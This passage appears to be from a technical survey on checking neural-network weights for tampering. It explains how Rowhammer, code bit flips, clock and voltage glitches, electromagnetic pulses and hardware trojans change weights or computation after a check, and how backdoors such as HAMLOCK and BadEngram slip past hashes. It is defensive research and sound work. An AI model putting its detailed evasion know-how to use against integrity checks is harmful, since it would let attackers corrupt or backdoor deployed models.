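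If a fault changes a weight from 5 to −123 in the chip's buffer, hashing the DRAM after the run, as ModelShield does, won't detect it because the DRAM still holds 5. A message authentication code (MAC) engine at the chip's edge also reads 5. Only a check on the buffer's output would read −123, and even that check would pass if the fault occurred in the multiplier instead. The chip soon erases the evidence by overwriting the buffer with the next slice of weights.

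### The time-of-check to time-of-use gap

If the system reads the weights once for the check and again for the computation, they can change in between. Security researchers call this interval the time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

The gap between checking the weights and using them is longest when the system checks them only at loading. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained on computers spread around the world. Each worker that generates text for the training downloads the latest weights in pieces, assembles them and compares their SHA-256 hash with a reference from the training machines. If the hashes differ, the worker discards the weights and tries the next version. The check is a good defence against damaged downloads, but it can't detect a bit that flips in the worker's memory afterwards.

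A passed check on the CPU also doesn't prove that the GPU will run the same weights, because someone with access to the connection between them or to the GPU's memory can change the weights after the CPU has hashed them. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that a CPU can take several minutes to compute the SHA-256 hash of a 100-gigabyte model. When checks are this slow, operators are tempted to save the result and reuse it later, when it may be out of date.

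Spoczynski and Melara move the hashing to the GPU, so the transfer from the CPU no longer falls between the hash and the use of the weights. But the GPU still reads its DRAM once to hash the weights and again to multiply them, and the weights could be changed between the two reads. In one diagram they present the problem as solved, but elsewhere they say, more accurately, that hashing on the GPU reduces the opportunities for such attacks.

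One example of run-time monitoring repeats the check every 30 seconds. On an RTX A6000, a model with 14 billion 8-bit weights takes at least 18 milliseconds to generate each word fragment, so someone who alters the weights just after a check could corrupt up to about 1,600 fragments before the next one. The 30-second gap is also long enough for a known attack. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) gained write access to all of an A6000's memory in under 20 seconds, with error correction off and after several hours of searching for weak cells.

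Instead of restoring the weights before each check, such an attacker could leave the original weights in place and change the GPU's page tables, which map a program's addresses to locations in memory. The same addresses would then point to the original weights during the check and to altered ones during the computation. The GPU normally manages memory in 2-megabyte pages, so altering one weight this way would take only one extra page.

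RADAR checks weights as they arrive in the cache, to try to avoid a gap between checking them and using them. Li and colleagues chose this partly because earlier work had shown that run-time attacks can get around periodic checks. They assume the program is well designed and fetches each weight only once, so that the bytes checked are also the bytes used.

Interleaving the weights makes it harder to keep them in the cache between the check and the multiplication. In ResNet-18, the 512 weights in a group lie about 512 places apart, so a group spans 256 kilobytes, while the simulated processor's second-level cache holds only 64 kilobytes. If the processor reads a large layer in storage order, the group's first weights will have left the cache before the processor finishes the group's sum, and it will have to fetch them from DRAM again for the multiplication.

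The computation can start before the check finishes, as long as both use the same bytes and the system holds back the result until the check passes. *SILK* places a guard between the memory and the accelerator and keeps each output on the chip until the weights and KV cache data used to compute it have passed. If any of that data fails, the chip discards the output.

### Where each check can detect tampering

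The table compares checks at three points. The software check hashes the copy in DRAM, a MAC engine at the chip's edge checks data as it arrives, and the check at the buffer's output reads the weights just before they enter the multipliers. "Caught" assumes that the check covers the altered weight and that no collision occurs.

| Place of tampering | Software | Chip edge | Buffer output |
|---|---|---|---|
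| DRAM cell | Caught if the flip is present during the check | Caught | Caught |
| Memory bus | Missed if only the later fetch is altered | Caught | Caught |
| Load path on the chip | Missed if only the later fetch is altered | Missed | Caught |
| Buffer | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Multiplier | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Program code | Missed unless the hash covers the code | Caught if the code is in authenticated DRAM | Missed |
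| Reference copy | Missed if it matches the altered weights | Missed if it matches the altered weights | Missed if it matches the altered weights |

A software hash check can sometimes detect faults on the bus and the load path. A hashing program that runs on the accelerator fetches weights through the same wires as the network, so a permanent fault there would probably change the hash too. An attacker who can time the fault will cause it when the check isn't running.

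The buffer's output is the best place to check the weights, but a check there has to keep up with the multipliers. SANAI, the hidden-parity scheme by Rahaman and colleagues, checks weights on the wires between an on-chip weight memory and a grid of 64 multiplying units. It checks them in blocks of 16, but the grid needs new weights every clock cycle, so the grid has presumably started using a block by the time the check finishes. The circuit therefore only raises an alarm and leaves the repair to software. Correcting each block before it reached the grid would have required a second on-chip memory of 140,384 bytes, as large as the complete set of weights.

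A faulty multiplier, or a hardware trojan in the arithmetic circuits, can turn correct weights into wrong outputs, and no check on the weights will detect this.

### The assumption that on-chip memory is safe

RADAR (Li and colleagues) and HASHTAG (Javaheripi and Koushanfar) both acknowledge this limit in their threat models, which assume that the attacker can't reach on-chip SRAM. Both papers apply the assumption to the golden signatures, but it must also hold for the weights. If someone can change the weights in the buffer after the check, protecting the signatures doesn't help.

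Javaheripi and Koushanfar add that HASHTAG's secrets would be hard to hit even in DRAM because they take up less than 5 kilobytes. Rowhammer attacks have improved since then. At the density that GPUThor found on an RTX A5000, 5 kilobytes would contain about two weak bits on average. But a random flip in a stored hash causes a false alarm, so an attacker would still need exactly the right flips to avoid detection.

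In *BARE-AI* (2026), Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues make the best case for trusting SRAM. Rowhammer depends on charge leaking from DRAM cells, whereas an SRAM cell is a circuit that actively holds its value while powered. Ordinary software also can't open rows of on-chip SRAM at will, and an attacker's program can't address the memory the researchers want to protect.

They make this argument for the few kilobytes that belong to a hardware monitor, and only part of it applies to weight buffers. The difference in cell type matters just as much for weights. The argument about addresses works for a buffer that only the accelerator's controller can use, but less well for a GPU cache, which holds data from ordinary program addresses. Even there, the ability to fill the cache is not enough to let a program change another program's weights.

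Because the monitor is small, protecting it also takes little extra memory. A standard error-correcting code adds 12.5% to its memory, or a few hundred bytes. For the H200's 50-megabyte cache, the same proportion would be more than 6 megabytes.

Rahaman and colleagues' threat model includes weights in on-chip SRAM or cache, which an attacker might change with voltage or clock glitches, electromagnetic pulses or lasers. They exclude attackers who can physically modify the chip, and concede that a hardware trojan could bypass any monitor on it.

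The assumption is therefore reasonable for a server in a locked data centre, where the likely attacker is another customer using Rowhammer. It is much weaker for a camera, a car or any other device the attacker can hold, especially since researchers have already demonstrated faults inside chips.

### Flips in program code

An attacker limited to DRAM can also get past a hash over the weights, because the output depends on the program as well. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2024) showed that flipping one bit of the program can be enough. The paper's attack, FrameFlip, targets OpenBLAS, a library that PyTorch and other frameworks use for matrix multiplication on CPUs.

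The attack changes a conditional jump, an instruction that decides which part of the program runs next. On x86 processors, the code for "jump if not equal" is 01110101 and the code for "jump if equal" is 01110100. Flipping the last bit reverses the decision, and the result is still a valid instruction, so the program doesn't necessarily crash.

The attackers first searched offline for a jump instruction where a flipped bit would ruin accuracy without causing crashes or warnings. On the target machine, they forced the operating system to reload the library until the right part of it landed on a suitable weak memory cell, and then hammered the neighbouring rows. The operating system doesn't detect the flip because no program has written to the page, so it keeps supplying the altered library until the machine restarts.

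| Network (ImageNet) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.59% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 0.00% |

Many of the same jumps also worked on other networks and datasets, so the attacker doesn't need to know the model or its weights. RADAR's signatures would all still match, because the attack doesn't change the weights. Li and colleagues argue that all the defences they list, including RADAR, fail for this reason, but they ran the attack against only one of them, DeepDyve.

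DeepDyve uses a small second network to check the main network's answers. Both networks called the damaged library, and DeepDyve had a false alarm rate of 99.42%. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because the alarms no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But an operator who got an alarm on nearly every input would at least know that something was wrong.

Networks compiled into standalone programs are vulnerable in the same way. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 such programs and found, on average, 16,599 bits in each program's code that could ruin the network if flipped. In tests on real DDR4 memory, the attack needed an average of 1.4 flips to reduce accuracy to random guessing. Storing the weights as small integers gave no protection, since the attack doesn't change the weights.

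FrameFlip worked only on CPUs, but *GPUBreach* extended the idea to GPUs. Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer to take over the page tables and then overwrote one branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix library. Accuracy fell from 57–80% to about 0.1% on all five image classifiers, and running time changed by less than 7%. They could have overwritten the weights but chose the code because integrity checks easily detect altered weights.

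A thousand random attempts over 24 hours found no branch that ruined every model. A step-by-step search then narrowed 5,436 branches to 25 and found one in under two hours.

Error correction would have stopped the original attack, but in *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues later gained the same kind of control with error correction on. They didn't repeat the code tampering, though it would presumably work.

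The obvious remedy is to hash the code too, since it rarely changes and is small compared with a large model. But ordinary users can't inspect the code in an NVIDIA GPU's memory, so NVIDIA would probably have to provide the check. Hashing the code also wouldn't protect the page tables or the step sizes of quantised weights.

Attackers can also exploit a check that covers only part of the model's files. *ShadowLogic* (2025) describes a backdoor in the computational graph, the list of operations that the network performs. The weights stay the same, so the paper recommends hashing the whole graph and publishing the hashes of trusted versions. The attack in *BadEngram* (2026) targets language models that look up information in a large memory table. It alters six arrays of weights that control how the model uses the table but leaves the table itself unchanged, so a hash of the table alone would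 still match.

### Whether the reference was clean

If the weights already contained a backdoor when someone computed the golden signature, every later check will pass.

*BadEngram* includes a tool that protects models between the publisher and the user. The publisher signs a list of every file's hash, and the user's machine checks the signature and the hashes before loading. In a test on a full-size model, the tool accepted the original and identified exactly the six altered arrays in the attacked version. The paper states that the tool can't detect a model that was malicious when the publisher signed it, a compromised signing or build system, or changes after loading.

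The reference hash also has to reach the user unaltered. *INTELLECT-2* sends it through the same relay servers that distribute the weights, and treats those servers as trusted. Unless the workers check a signature on the hash, someone who controlled a relay could replace the weights and the hash together.

Even an honest publisher's hash often covers different weights from those in memory. As Spoczynski and Melara point out, every fine-tuning or quantisation step produces new weights that need a new hash and signature. If an operator converts a publisher's signed 16-bit weights to 8 bits, the publisher's hash no longer applies, and the operator has to compute a new golden signature from the converted weights. Any error or attack during the conversion then becomes part of the reference. If the conversion is deterministic, the operator can reduce this risk by repeating it on a separate machine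 and comparing the hashes.

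## Faults injected into on-chip buffers and logic

Even with a clean reference and a strong hash, an attacker can cause errors while the accelerator runs. Disturbing the clock, power supply or circuits at the right moment can make a correctly built chip use a wrong weight, or multiply the right one incorrectly, while the copy in DRAM stays intact. Whether a weight check detects the error depends on where in the chip it arises.

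### Timing violations

A digital chip works in steps set by its clock. At each tick, registers (small stores for single values) capture whatever is on their input wires, and the logic between them has until the next tick to produce a new result. The result is reliable only if

t_logic + t_setup ≤ T

where T is the time between ticks, t_logic is the time the signal takes to pass through the gates, and t_setup is the short time for which the value must hold still before the tick. If the left side is larger, the register may capture the previous value or a mixture of old and new bits. Engineers call this a timing violation.

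An attacker can cause a timing fault with an extra or early clock tick, which shortens the clock period T, or with a dip in the supply voltage, which slows the gates and lengthens the logic delay t_logic. At 300 MHz, for example, a multiplier has 3.3 ns per step. If it normally needs 3.0 ns, a dip that slows it by 20% raises that to 3.6 ns, and it doesn't finish before the next tick. At 150 MHz the same circuit would have 6.7 ns and would still finish in time.

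*Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (2026) explains that clock glitches need access to the chip's clock network, which makes them harder to deploy than voltage glitches but more predictable. An attacker might get that access through an external clock pin or the software that controls the clock generator, according to *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025).

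If the value that arrives late is a weight being loaded into the buffer, the chip stores a wrong weight, which a later check can still detect. If it is the product of a multiplication, every copy of the weights is correct and only the result is wrong.

### Glitches in the clock

In *Imperceptible misclassification attack on deep learning accelerator by glitch injection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues disturbed the clock of an accelerator built on a ZCU102 FPGA board. The glitches corrupted the multiply-and-add units in the convolution layers. Lee and colleagues report in their survey that disturbing about 0.1% of clock cycles significantly reduced accuracy, even when the attacker knew nothing about the network, but they don't say by how much.

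Even one faulty cycle in a thousand adds up to many faults. In *Deep-Dup* (Rakin, Luo and colleagues, 2020), an attack described below, ResNet-50 took 0.588 seconds per image on a similar FPGA running at 150 MHz. That is about 88 million cycles, so faults in 0.1% of them would mean about 88,000 faults per image. The gradient-guided search of 2019 ruined the same network with only 11 bit flips, though a flipped weight does damage every time the chip uses it.

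Fewer glitches can have a greater effect if they hit the right step. In *Precision Strike*, Malik, Aydin and Aysu (2025) used a single clock glitch in the last step of an FPGA network, where the chip picks the class with the highest score. The glitch can make the chip skip the correct class. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* that the attacker doesn't choose which class wins instead. They also object that the clock-glitch experiments on FPGAs assume an attacker who knows the hardware design and can alter its internal clock.

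None of the three weight checks (by software reading DRAM, by an engine at the chip's edge, or at the buffer's output) would detect either attack, because the weights are correct at all three points. A check on the arithmetic, such as comparing row sums before and after a multiplication, could detect the first attack but not the second, which happens after the last multiplication.

Glitches can also make a processor skip instructions. Hommes and colleagues describe an experiment by Fukuda and colleagues on an 8-bit microcontroller, in which a clock glitch ended a loop in the network's final layer too early. The network then assigned every input to the first class. This kind of fault could also defeat a software hash check directly. The check ends with a branch that accepts or rejects the weights, and an attacker who makes the processor skip that branch may get altered weights accepted even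 though the hashes differ.

### Faults from another tenant on an FPGA

An attacker can sometimes inject faults without touching the device. If two customers share an FPGA, their circuits may have separate memory and clocks but still draw power from the same supply network. When one customer's circuit suddenly draws a large current, the voltage dips for both, and the other customer's logic slows down.

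In *DeepStrike*, Luo, Gongye and colleagues (2021) tested this on a PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA board, with LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits. The attacker had no details of the network and no access to its inputs or outputs. However, the attacker's circuit could identify which layer was running by sensing small changes in voltage, which differ from layer to layer.

The second convolution layer was the most sensitive, and 4,500 disturbances while it ran lowered accuracy from 96.17% to about 82%. Disturbances at random moments lowered it much less. Luo and colleagues conclude that the attack can significantly lower accuracy, but 82% is far above the 10% expected from guessing, and the LeNet-5 network they tested is tiny by current standards.

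They also tested the multipliers separately and found two kinds of error. Some outputs seemed random, while others were the correct result for the previous inputs because the multiplier had not finished in time. The second kind does less harm, since the correct product arrives one cycle later and may still enter the sum. The multipliers were especially vulnerable because designers often run them at twice the speed of the surrounding logic, which leaves less time to spare. As with the clock glitches, the errors arise in the arithmetic, so no check on the weights can detect them.

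Deep-Dup uses the same kind of voltage dip but strikes earlier, while weights travel from DRAM to the on-chip buffer. The weights arrive in packages, one per clock cycle. If a package is late, the receiver captures it twice and loses the next one. With one weight per package, the effect looks like this:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent from DRAM | 5 | 90 | −3 | 12 |
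| Received in the buffer | 5 | 90 | 90 | 12 |

The attacker can't choose the new value, only which package to replace with the one before it. A search on a copy of the network finds the replacements that do the most damage. Rakin and colleagues used a ZCU104 board and reported these results for attackers with a full copy, each the best of three runs:

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Duplications |
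|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 90.77% | 10.92% | 28 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 90.38% | 10.94% | 77 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 70.79% | 0.19% | 1 |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 69.35% | 0.18% | 106 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 72.97% | 0.19% | 175 |

The larger ResNets needed roughly ten times as many duplications as the 2019 search needed bit flips, presumably because replacing a weight with its neighbour usually does less harm than flipping its most significant bit (MSB). The choice of package matters a great deal, since a hundred random duplications lowered VGG-11's accuracy only from 90.23% to 90.04%.

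Even without a copy of the network, an attacker who can submit inputs and read the output scores can try duplications on the running FPGA and keep the most harmful ones. On the board, 30 duplications cut the score of YOLOv2, a network that finds objects in images, from 0.428 to 0.06. With 26 duplications, ResNet-50 misclassified every picture of an ostrich, and its overall accuracy fell to 46.96%.

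Software that hashes the weights in DRAM would miss this attack unless a duplication happened to occur during the hashing. Whether an authentication engine detects it depends on the engine's exact position. An engine next to the memory controller checks the −3 before the fault replaces it, so it misses the change. An engine at the entrance to the buffer receives 90 twice, so the tag doesn't match. The SHA-256 circuit that Zhang and colleagues placed between the buffer and the multipliers would also catch the change.

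RADAR, which adds up weights as they arrive on the chip, would be less reliable here than against flipped MSBs. Changing a weight from −3 to 90 shifts the group's sum by 93. The signature changes only if the sum crosses a multiple of 128, which happens about 73% of the time if the sum is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples.

Since Deep-Dup affects only weights in transit, one defence is to keep the most sensitive layers on the chip permanently. Rakin and colleagues tried this with three layers of ResNet-20, and the number of duplications needed to make the network misclassify nearly all images of one class rose from 14 to 29. As with hashes over selected layers, the attack shifted to the unprotected layers.

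The attacker also has to repeat the duplication for each image they want to affect, because YOLOv2's weights cross the bus again every time, whereas a bit flip in DRAM persists between images. Each repeat gives a check at the buffer another chance to detect the attack.

How realistic these attacks are depends mainly on whether cloud providers let strangers share an FPGA at the same time. Rakin and colleagues acknowledge that providers didn't yet offer this at the time of writing, but argue that providers probably would later. Providers can reject designs with obvious power-wasting circuits, but both teams used circuits that pass the usual design checks.

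### Lasers and electromagnetic pulses

Physical access gives an attacker more direct methods. A laser can disturb a very small part of a chip, but it requires specialised laboratory equipment, and the attacker usually has to open the package. An electromagnetic pulse works through the package. A small coil above the chip produces a rapidly changing magnetic field, which induces currents in the wiring below. These currents can flip bits in memory and registers or cause timing violations.

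Hommes and colleagues describe experiments in which Dumont and colleagues used a laser to force bits to 1 as a 32-bit microcontroller loaded weights from flash memory. Setting the top bit makes a positive weight negative but leaves a negative one unchanged, because its top bit is already 1. Only a check on the value that the microcontroller actually loaded would detect the change.

Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) provide the best evidence on a commercial accelerator in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*. They removed the casing of the stick, a small device that plugs into a USB port, and ran three ImageNet classifiers on it. In each trial they applied one pulse, either during a run or while the stick was idle with the network already loaded. They ran 256 trials for each combination.

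| Network | Clean accuracy | Lasting collapse, pulse during run | Lasting collapse, pulse while idle | Stick failed, pulse during run | Stick failed, pulse while idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.1% | 24% | 18% | 19% | 13% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.1% | 31% | 27% | 19% | 20% |
| VGG-11 | 70.9% | 19% | 29% | 40% | 12% |

In a lasting collapse, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until the user reloaded the network. The stick kept returning answers without reporting an error. A hash check at loading would have passed in all these trials, because the pulse came after the network was loaded.

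These rates apply to the most sensitive spot that Kučerák and colleagues found. When they scanned the idle stick with pulses at 2,750 random positions, only three caused a clear collapse. They tested only one stick and didn't run an equally long series without pulses, although accuracy without pulses didn't drift from day to day.

The pulses could have damaged the stick's on-chip memory, its separate DRAM, the program code or settings such as scaling factors, so the experiment doesn't prove that they changed weights on the chip. Hashing the DRAM again would reveal altered weights there, but not damage inside the chip. The user can't run this check, because Intel's software offers no way to read the weights back. Kučerák and colleagues suggest classifying a known image at intervals and comparing the result with a stored answer, which detects only faults that change the result for that image.

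The same team, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), tested static memory directly in *The Weight of a Bit*. They loaded pieces of four image classifiers into a 4-megabyte SRAM chip, applied one pulse, and read the contents back. Each pulse changed about 6% to 7.5% of the bits, or at least two million. They then put each damaged piece back into its network, which ran on an ordinary GPU. The table shows accuracy after damage to a piece from the start, middle or end of the network.

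| Network and format | Clean | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integers | 75.24% | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integers | 68.19% | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 68.34% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.31% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |

In the result that Breier and colleagues emphasise, 8-bit VGG-11 keeps an accuracy of around 70%. This happens only when the pulse hits the middle of the network, where one layer has about 100 million weights, so a few wrong ones hardly matter. Damage to the first layers reduced every network in the table to chance accuracy.

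The paper's explanation of why integer weights are robust also needs correcting. Many of the damaged bytes became 11111110 or 11111111, which are −2 and −1 in two's complement, not the largest possible values as the paper describes them. Both are close to zero, so they do little harm. In a floating-point exponent, the same bits produce enormous or invalid numbers. A pulse that left a different pattern might do much more harm to integer weights.

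SRAM cells actively hold their values, which protects them from Rowhammer, but the experiment shows that this doesn't protect an SRAM chip from a strong pulse. If a pulse flipped bits in an accelerator's buffer the same way, a hash over DRAM and an engine at the chip's edge would both miss it, but a check at the buffer's output would almost certainly catch it. Ordinary error correction might not repair the damage, because if 6% of the bits flipped, spread evenly, each 64-bit word would have about four errors, and the standard code repairs only one.

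But the target was a separate memory chip without error correction. The damage followed a regular pattern of addresses, which suggests that the pulse disturbed the circuits for accessing the memory, either along with the cells or instead of them. A buffer inside a large processor is a different target, and Breier and colleagues leave such chips to future work.

### GPUs and datacentre accelerators

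As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown an attack that changes weights in the on-chip memory of a datacentre accelerator. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier physical fault experiments on neural networks, from 2018 to 2026, which targeted microcontrollers, FPGAs, Breier and colleagues' memory chip and the Neural Compute Stick. Their list covers embedded devices, so it would not include attacks on datacentre chips. However, the GPU attacks of 2025 and 2026 described earlier all went through DRAM.

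In the closest result on GPUs, researchers caused arithmetic errors in three ordinary NVIDIA GPUs by misusing the controls that adjust voltage and clock speed to save power. Accuracy on four networks fell by 69% on average, although faults at random moments had little effect. Changing these settings normally requires administrator rights, and an administrator could overwrite the weights instead. The advantage of the voltage attack is that it doesn't change the stored weights, so a hash check can't detect it.

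The other attacks are harder to use against GPUs in datacentres. Customers who share a GPU can run programs on it but can't add their own circuits, whereas FPGA customers can. Datacentres also restrict the physical access that an attacker would need to use coils or lasers. And since neural networks tolerate most random errors, an attacker has to hit the right layer at the right time, which is difficult on a chip that performs thousands of operations at once.

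Devices an attacker can hold have less protection. Mobile robots and industrial inspection lines use small accelerators like the Neural Compute Stick, and a single pulse from commercially available equipment could make the stick produce wrong outputs until the next reload.

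## Hardware trojans that change the computation after the check

An attacker who can alter the chip's design can build in an error as a hardware trojan, rather than having to inject a fault at the right step every time. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration of how this affects weight checks. It describes a trojan, added to a commercial accelerator, that replaces 30 weights of a traffic-sign classifier as the chip loads them. The altered network usually reads a stop sign as "right of way" if the sign carries a certain pattern, and it treats other signs normally. The weights in DRAM never change, so their hash always matches.

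Warnecke and colleagues cite an earlier trojan between memory and multipliers, which Hu and colleagues placed in an on-chip memory controller in 2021. But many earlier trojans require the attacker to know the model before the factory makes the chip.

### Access at the factory and in the field

Chipmakers usually don't know which models their customers will run, and often the model doesn't exist yet when the chip is made. The attacker therefore needs access both then and later, once the model is known.

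Before or during manufacture, the attacker adds a circuit that can replace weights but doesn't yet contain any replacements. The attacker could be the chip's designer, a supplier of ready-made circuit blocks, someone who intercepts the design files on their way to the factory, or the factory itself, and often needs no help from the others.

Later, the attacker needs access to a device that contains the chip. They copy the model from it, work out which weights to change, and program the new values into the trojan. They don't need the training data. With a car, they might get access during a routine inspection, by breaking in, by connecting remotely, or by infiltrating the company that deploys the model. They could also put the dormant trojan into every car and activate it only in a few.

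Different people can carry out the two steps without knowing the details of each other's work. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a way to score the severity of threats from attackers who cooperate across stages in this way.

### Replacing weights on the way into the buffer

The target was Xilinx's DPU, an accelerator design that customers load onto an FPGA. The version tested can hold about 560 kilobytes of weights on the chip. It ran VGG-16, whose convolution layers need over 14 megabytes at 8 bits per weight. A loading unit therefore fetches the weights in portions from DRAM, which the accelerator shares with the board's Arm processors, and writes them into the on-chip buffer.

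The trojan sits in the loading unit and compares the DRAM address of each load with a short stored list. If the address is on the list, the trojan replaces the selected weights with its own values as the unit writes the data to the buffer. Data from other addresses passes through unchanged. The multipliers then use the altered weights.

A hashing program on the Arm processors reads the clean weights directly from DRAM before, during and after the attack. A message authentication code (MAC) engine next to the memory controller would also check the clean weights. A check between the buffer and the multipliers would detect the replacement, unless the attacker has tampered with that check too.

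If the accelerator computes the hash itself, as a GPU does in Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry, the weights may pass through the same loading unit before they are hashed. A trojan that chose which weights to replace only by their address would then also replace them in the hash computation, and the check would fail. The DPU only runs neural network operations, so its owner has to compute the hash elsewhere.

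On a chip with fixed circuits, the attacker would need a hidden interface to program the trojan after delivery. Warnecke and colleagues didn't build one in their experiment. They loaded the replacement weights by changing the FPGA's configuration file. A hash over that file would have detected the change, even though a hash over the weights did not.

### Thirty weights and a 78% success rate

A trojan can store only a few values, so the backdoor has to change as few weights as possible. Warnecke and colleagues retrained only the last layer, using 30 photographs of stop signs from their own city, and penalised changes to the weights. They designed the trigger pattern to strongly activate one neuron.

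A larger pattern makes the backdoor much easier to compress. The table shows how many weights had to change for a 90% success rate on VGG-16, before the conversion to 8 bits:

| Share of the image covered | Earlier method (2018) | Warnecke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,339 | 617 |
| 2.25% | 1,092 | 80 |
| 4% | 87 | 63 |
| 6.25% | 60 | 7 |

Another kind of penalty reduced the number of changed weights to two for the largest pattern. But those two changes were large enough to alter the step size for 8-bit storage, which changed how all the other weights were rounded. After conversion, 43,739 stored weights differed from the original, far too many for a trojan to hold.

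Conversion also weakened the backdoor used in the hardware test. With the 6.25% pattern, seven changes had been enough for a 90% success rate before conversion. Afterwards, 30 changes gave 78.15%, and the rate levelled off near 83% after about 40. Conversion alone had lowered the clean network's accuracy on ordinary images from 97.43% to 94.49%. With the trojan, accuracy stayed at about 94%, so an accuracy test would not reveal it.

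The backdoor gave the intended result on 78% of triggered images. That is a serious failure rate for a stop sign, but too low to call the backdoor reliable. Warnecke and colleagues write in their abstract that it "reliably manipulates the recognition" when the trigger is present, and BIFOLD's *Machine Learning Backdoors in Hardware* (2024), an announcement from one of their institutes, repeats the word "reliably". The test used stored images, so it's unclear how well the pattern would work as a sticker seen from a moving car.

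The abstract also lists the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but this appears to be their share of the last layer, which has about 44,000 parameters. They make up less than 0.001% of the whole network, which makes the attack more impressive than the abstract suggests.

The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuitry by 0.24% according to the abstract, though the body of the paper gives only "below 1%". The trojan added no clock cycles, so the network ran as fast as before.

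Warnecke and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that such small backdoors exist regardless of the dataset and the size of the model. A face recogniser with 2,622 possible identities needed only five changes, with a pattern covering about 7% of the image. AlexNet, VGG-13 and VGG-19 needed between 499 and 654 changes, with a pattern covering 2.25%. More changes require more storage in the trojan, which makes it larger and easier to find.

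Software updates can also hinder the attacker, depending on how much they change the model. The replacement weights still worked fairly well after the clean model was trained further, with average success rates of 79% to 92% across three networks and four methods. A completely new model would need new replacement weights, and the attacker would have to access the device again.

### How likely such an attacker is

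Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker needs "significant capabilities". They argue that nation-states and multinational corporations have them, and that the threat is most realistic in military and aerospace systems, which increasingly depend on machine learning. They also point out that governments are concerned enough about the supply chain to subsidise domestic chip production through the European Chips Act and the US CHIPS and Science Act.

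The 2023 version of *Evil from Within* was more cautious. In a limitations section that is absent from the final paper, it conceded that perhaps only nation-states had the necessary skill, though other well-organised groups might too.

Such attacks are probably rare, because the attacker has to plant the trojan in the chip long before the target model exists and still needs access to the finished device. Someone with that much access to a car's computer could often replace the weights or the software directly. The trojan is worth the trouble mainly if the device checks its weights or the attacker wants to leave no trace in memory.

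In *HAMLOCK*, a paper on a related attack, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that nobody has observed widespread incidents with AI accelerators. As evidence that hardware attackers exist, they cite a backdoor that researchers reported in a military-grade FPGA in 2012 and an attack on Cisco's secure boot hardware. Neither case involved a neural network, and the Cisco case was a vulnerability that let researchers alter a chip's configuration, not a planted circuit. For a company that rents GPUs, stolen administrator passwords and Rowhammer are more pressing threats than trojans. A defence ministry that buys accelerators from abroad has more reason to worry about trojans.

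### A backdoor split between model and chip

HAMLOCK alters the official weights slightly and puts the rest of the backdoor in the chip, whereas Warnecke and colleagues leave the weights unchanged. The attacker edits the model so that one to three neurons produce unusually high values when an image contains a small square pattern. By itself, the edited model still classifies the image correctly. On the trojaned chip, one circuit monitors those neurons, and another raises the score of the attacker's chosen class when their values are high enough.

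Amgain and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In the first, the victim downloads an already edited model from a public site and sends it to a dishonest hardware manufacturer. In the second, the victim trains a clean model, and the manufacturer edits it while preparing the device.

If the victim downloads an edited model, the publisher's hash was computed from the edited weights, so those weights, which are half of the attack, pass the check. If the manufacturer edits a clean model, the owner's own hash would expose the change, provided the owner can read the weights in the delivered device and the manufacturer hasn't also converted them to another format. Amgain and colleagues consider reading the weights practically impossible, because they may be fixed in the chip or loaded when it runs. That seems too broad, since an owner may well be able to read weights that the device loads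 from external memory.

In tests on image classifiers, the version with one monitored neuron had a 100% success rate on every network. These are the results for the version with three neurons, which is harder to find by inspecting the model:

| Network | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after editing | Attack success, ordinary chip | Attack success, trojaned chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (digits) | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.1% | 100% |
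| VGG-16 | Traffic signs | 98.0% | 97.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Traffic signs | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.2% | 97.0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 91.1% | 0.5% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 92.9% | 91.6% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 71.6% | 68.8% | 0.1% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 65.6% | 64.8% | 0.1% | 97.0% |

The attacker needs only about 100 sample images to prepare the three-neuron version. Fine-tuning and pruning, which can remove ordinary backdoors, left the success rate of the one-neuron version at 100%. Amgain and colleagues explain that the edited model's output is already correct when the input contains the pattern, so further training has no error to correct.

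### Tests against backdoor detectors

Amgain and colleagues compared HAMLOCK with DFBA, an ordinary backdoor that sits entirely in the weights. They scored most detectors by how well each ranked triggered images as more suspicious than clean ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

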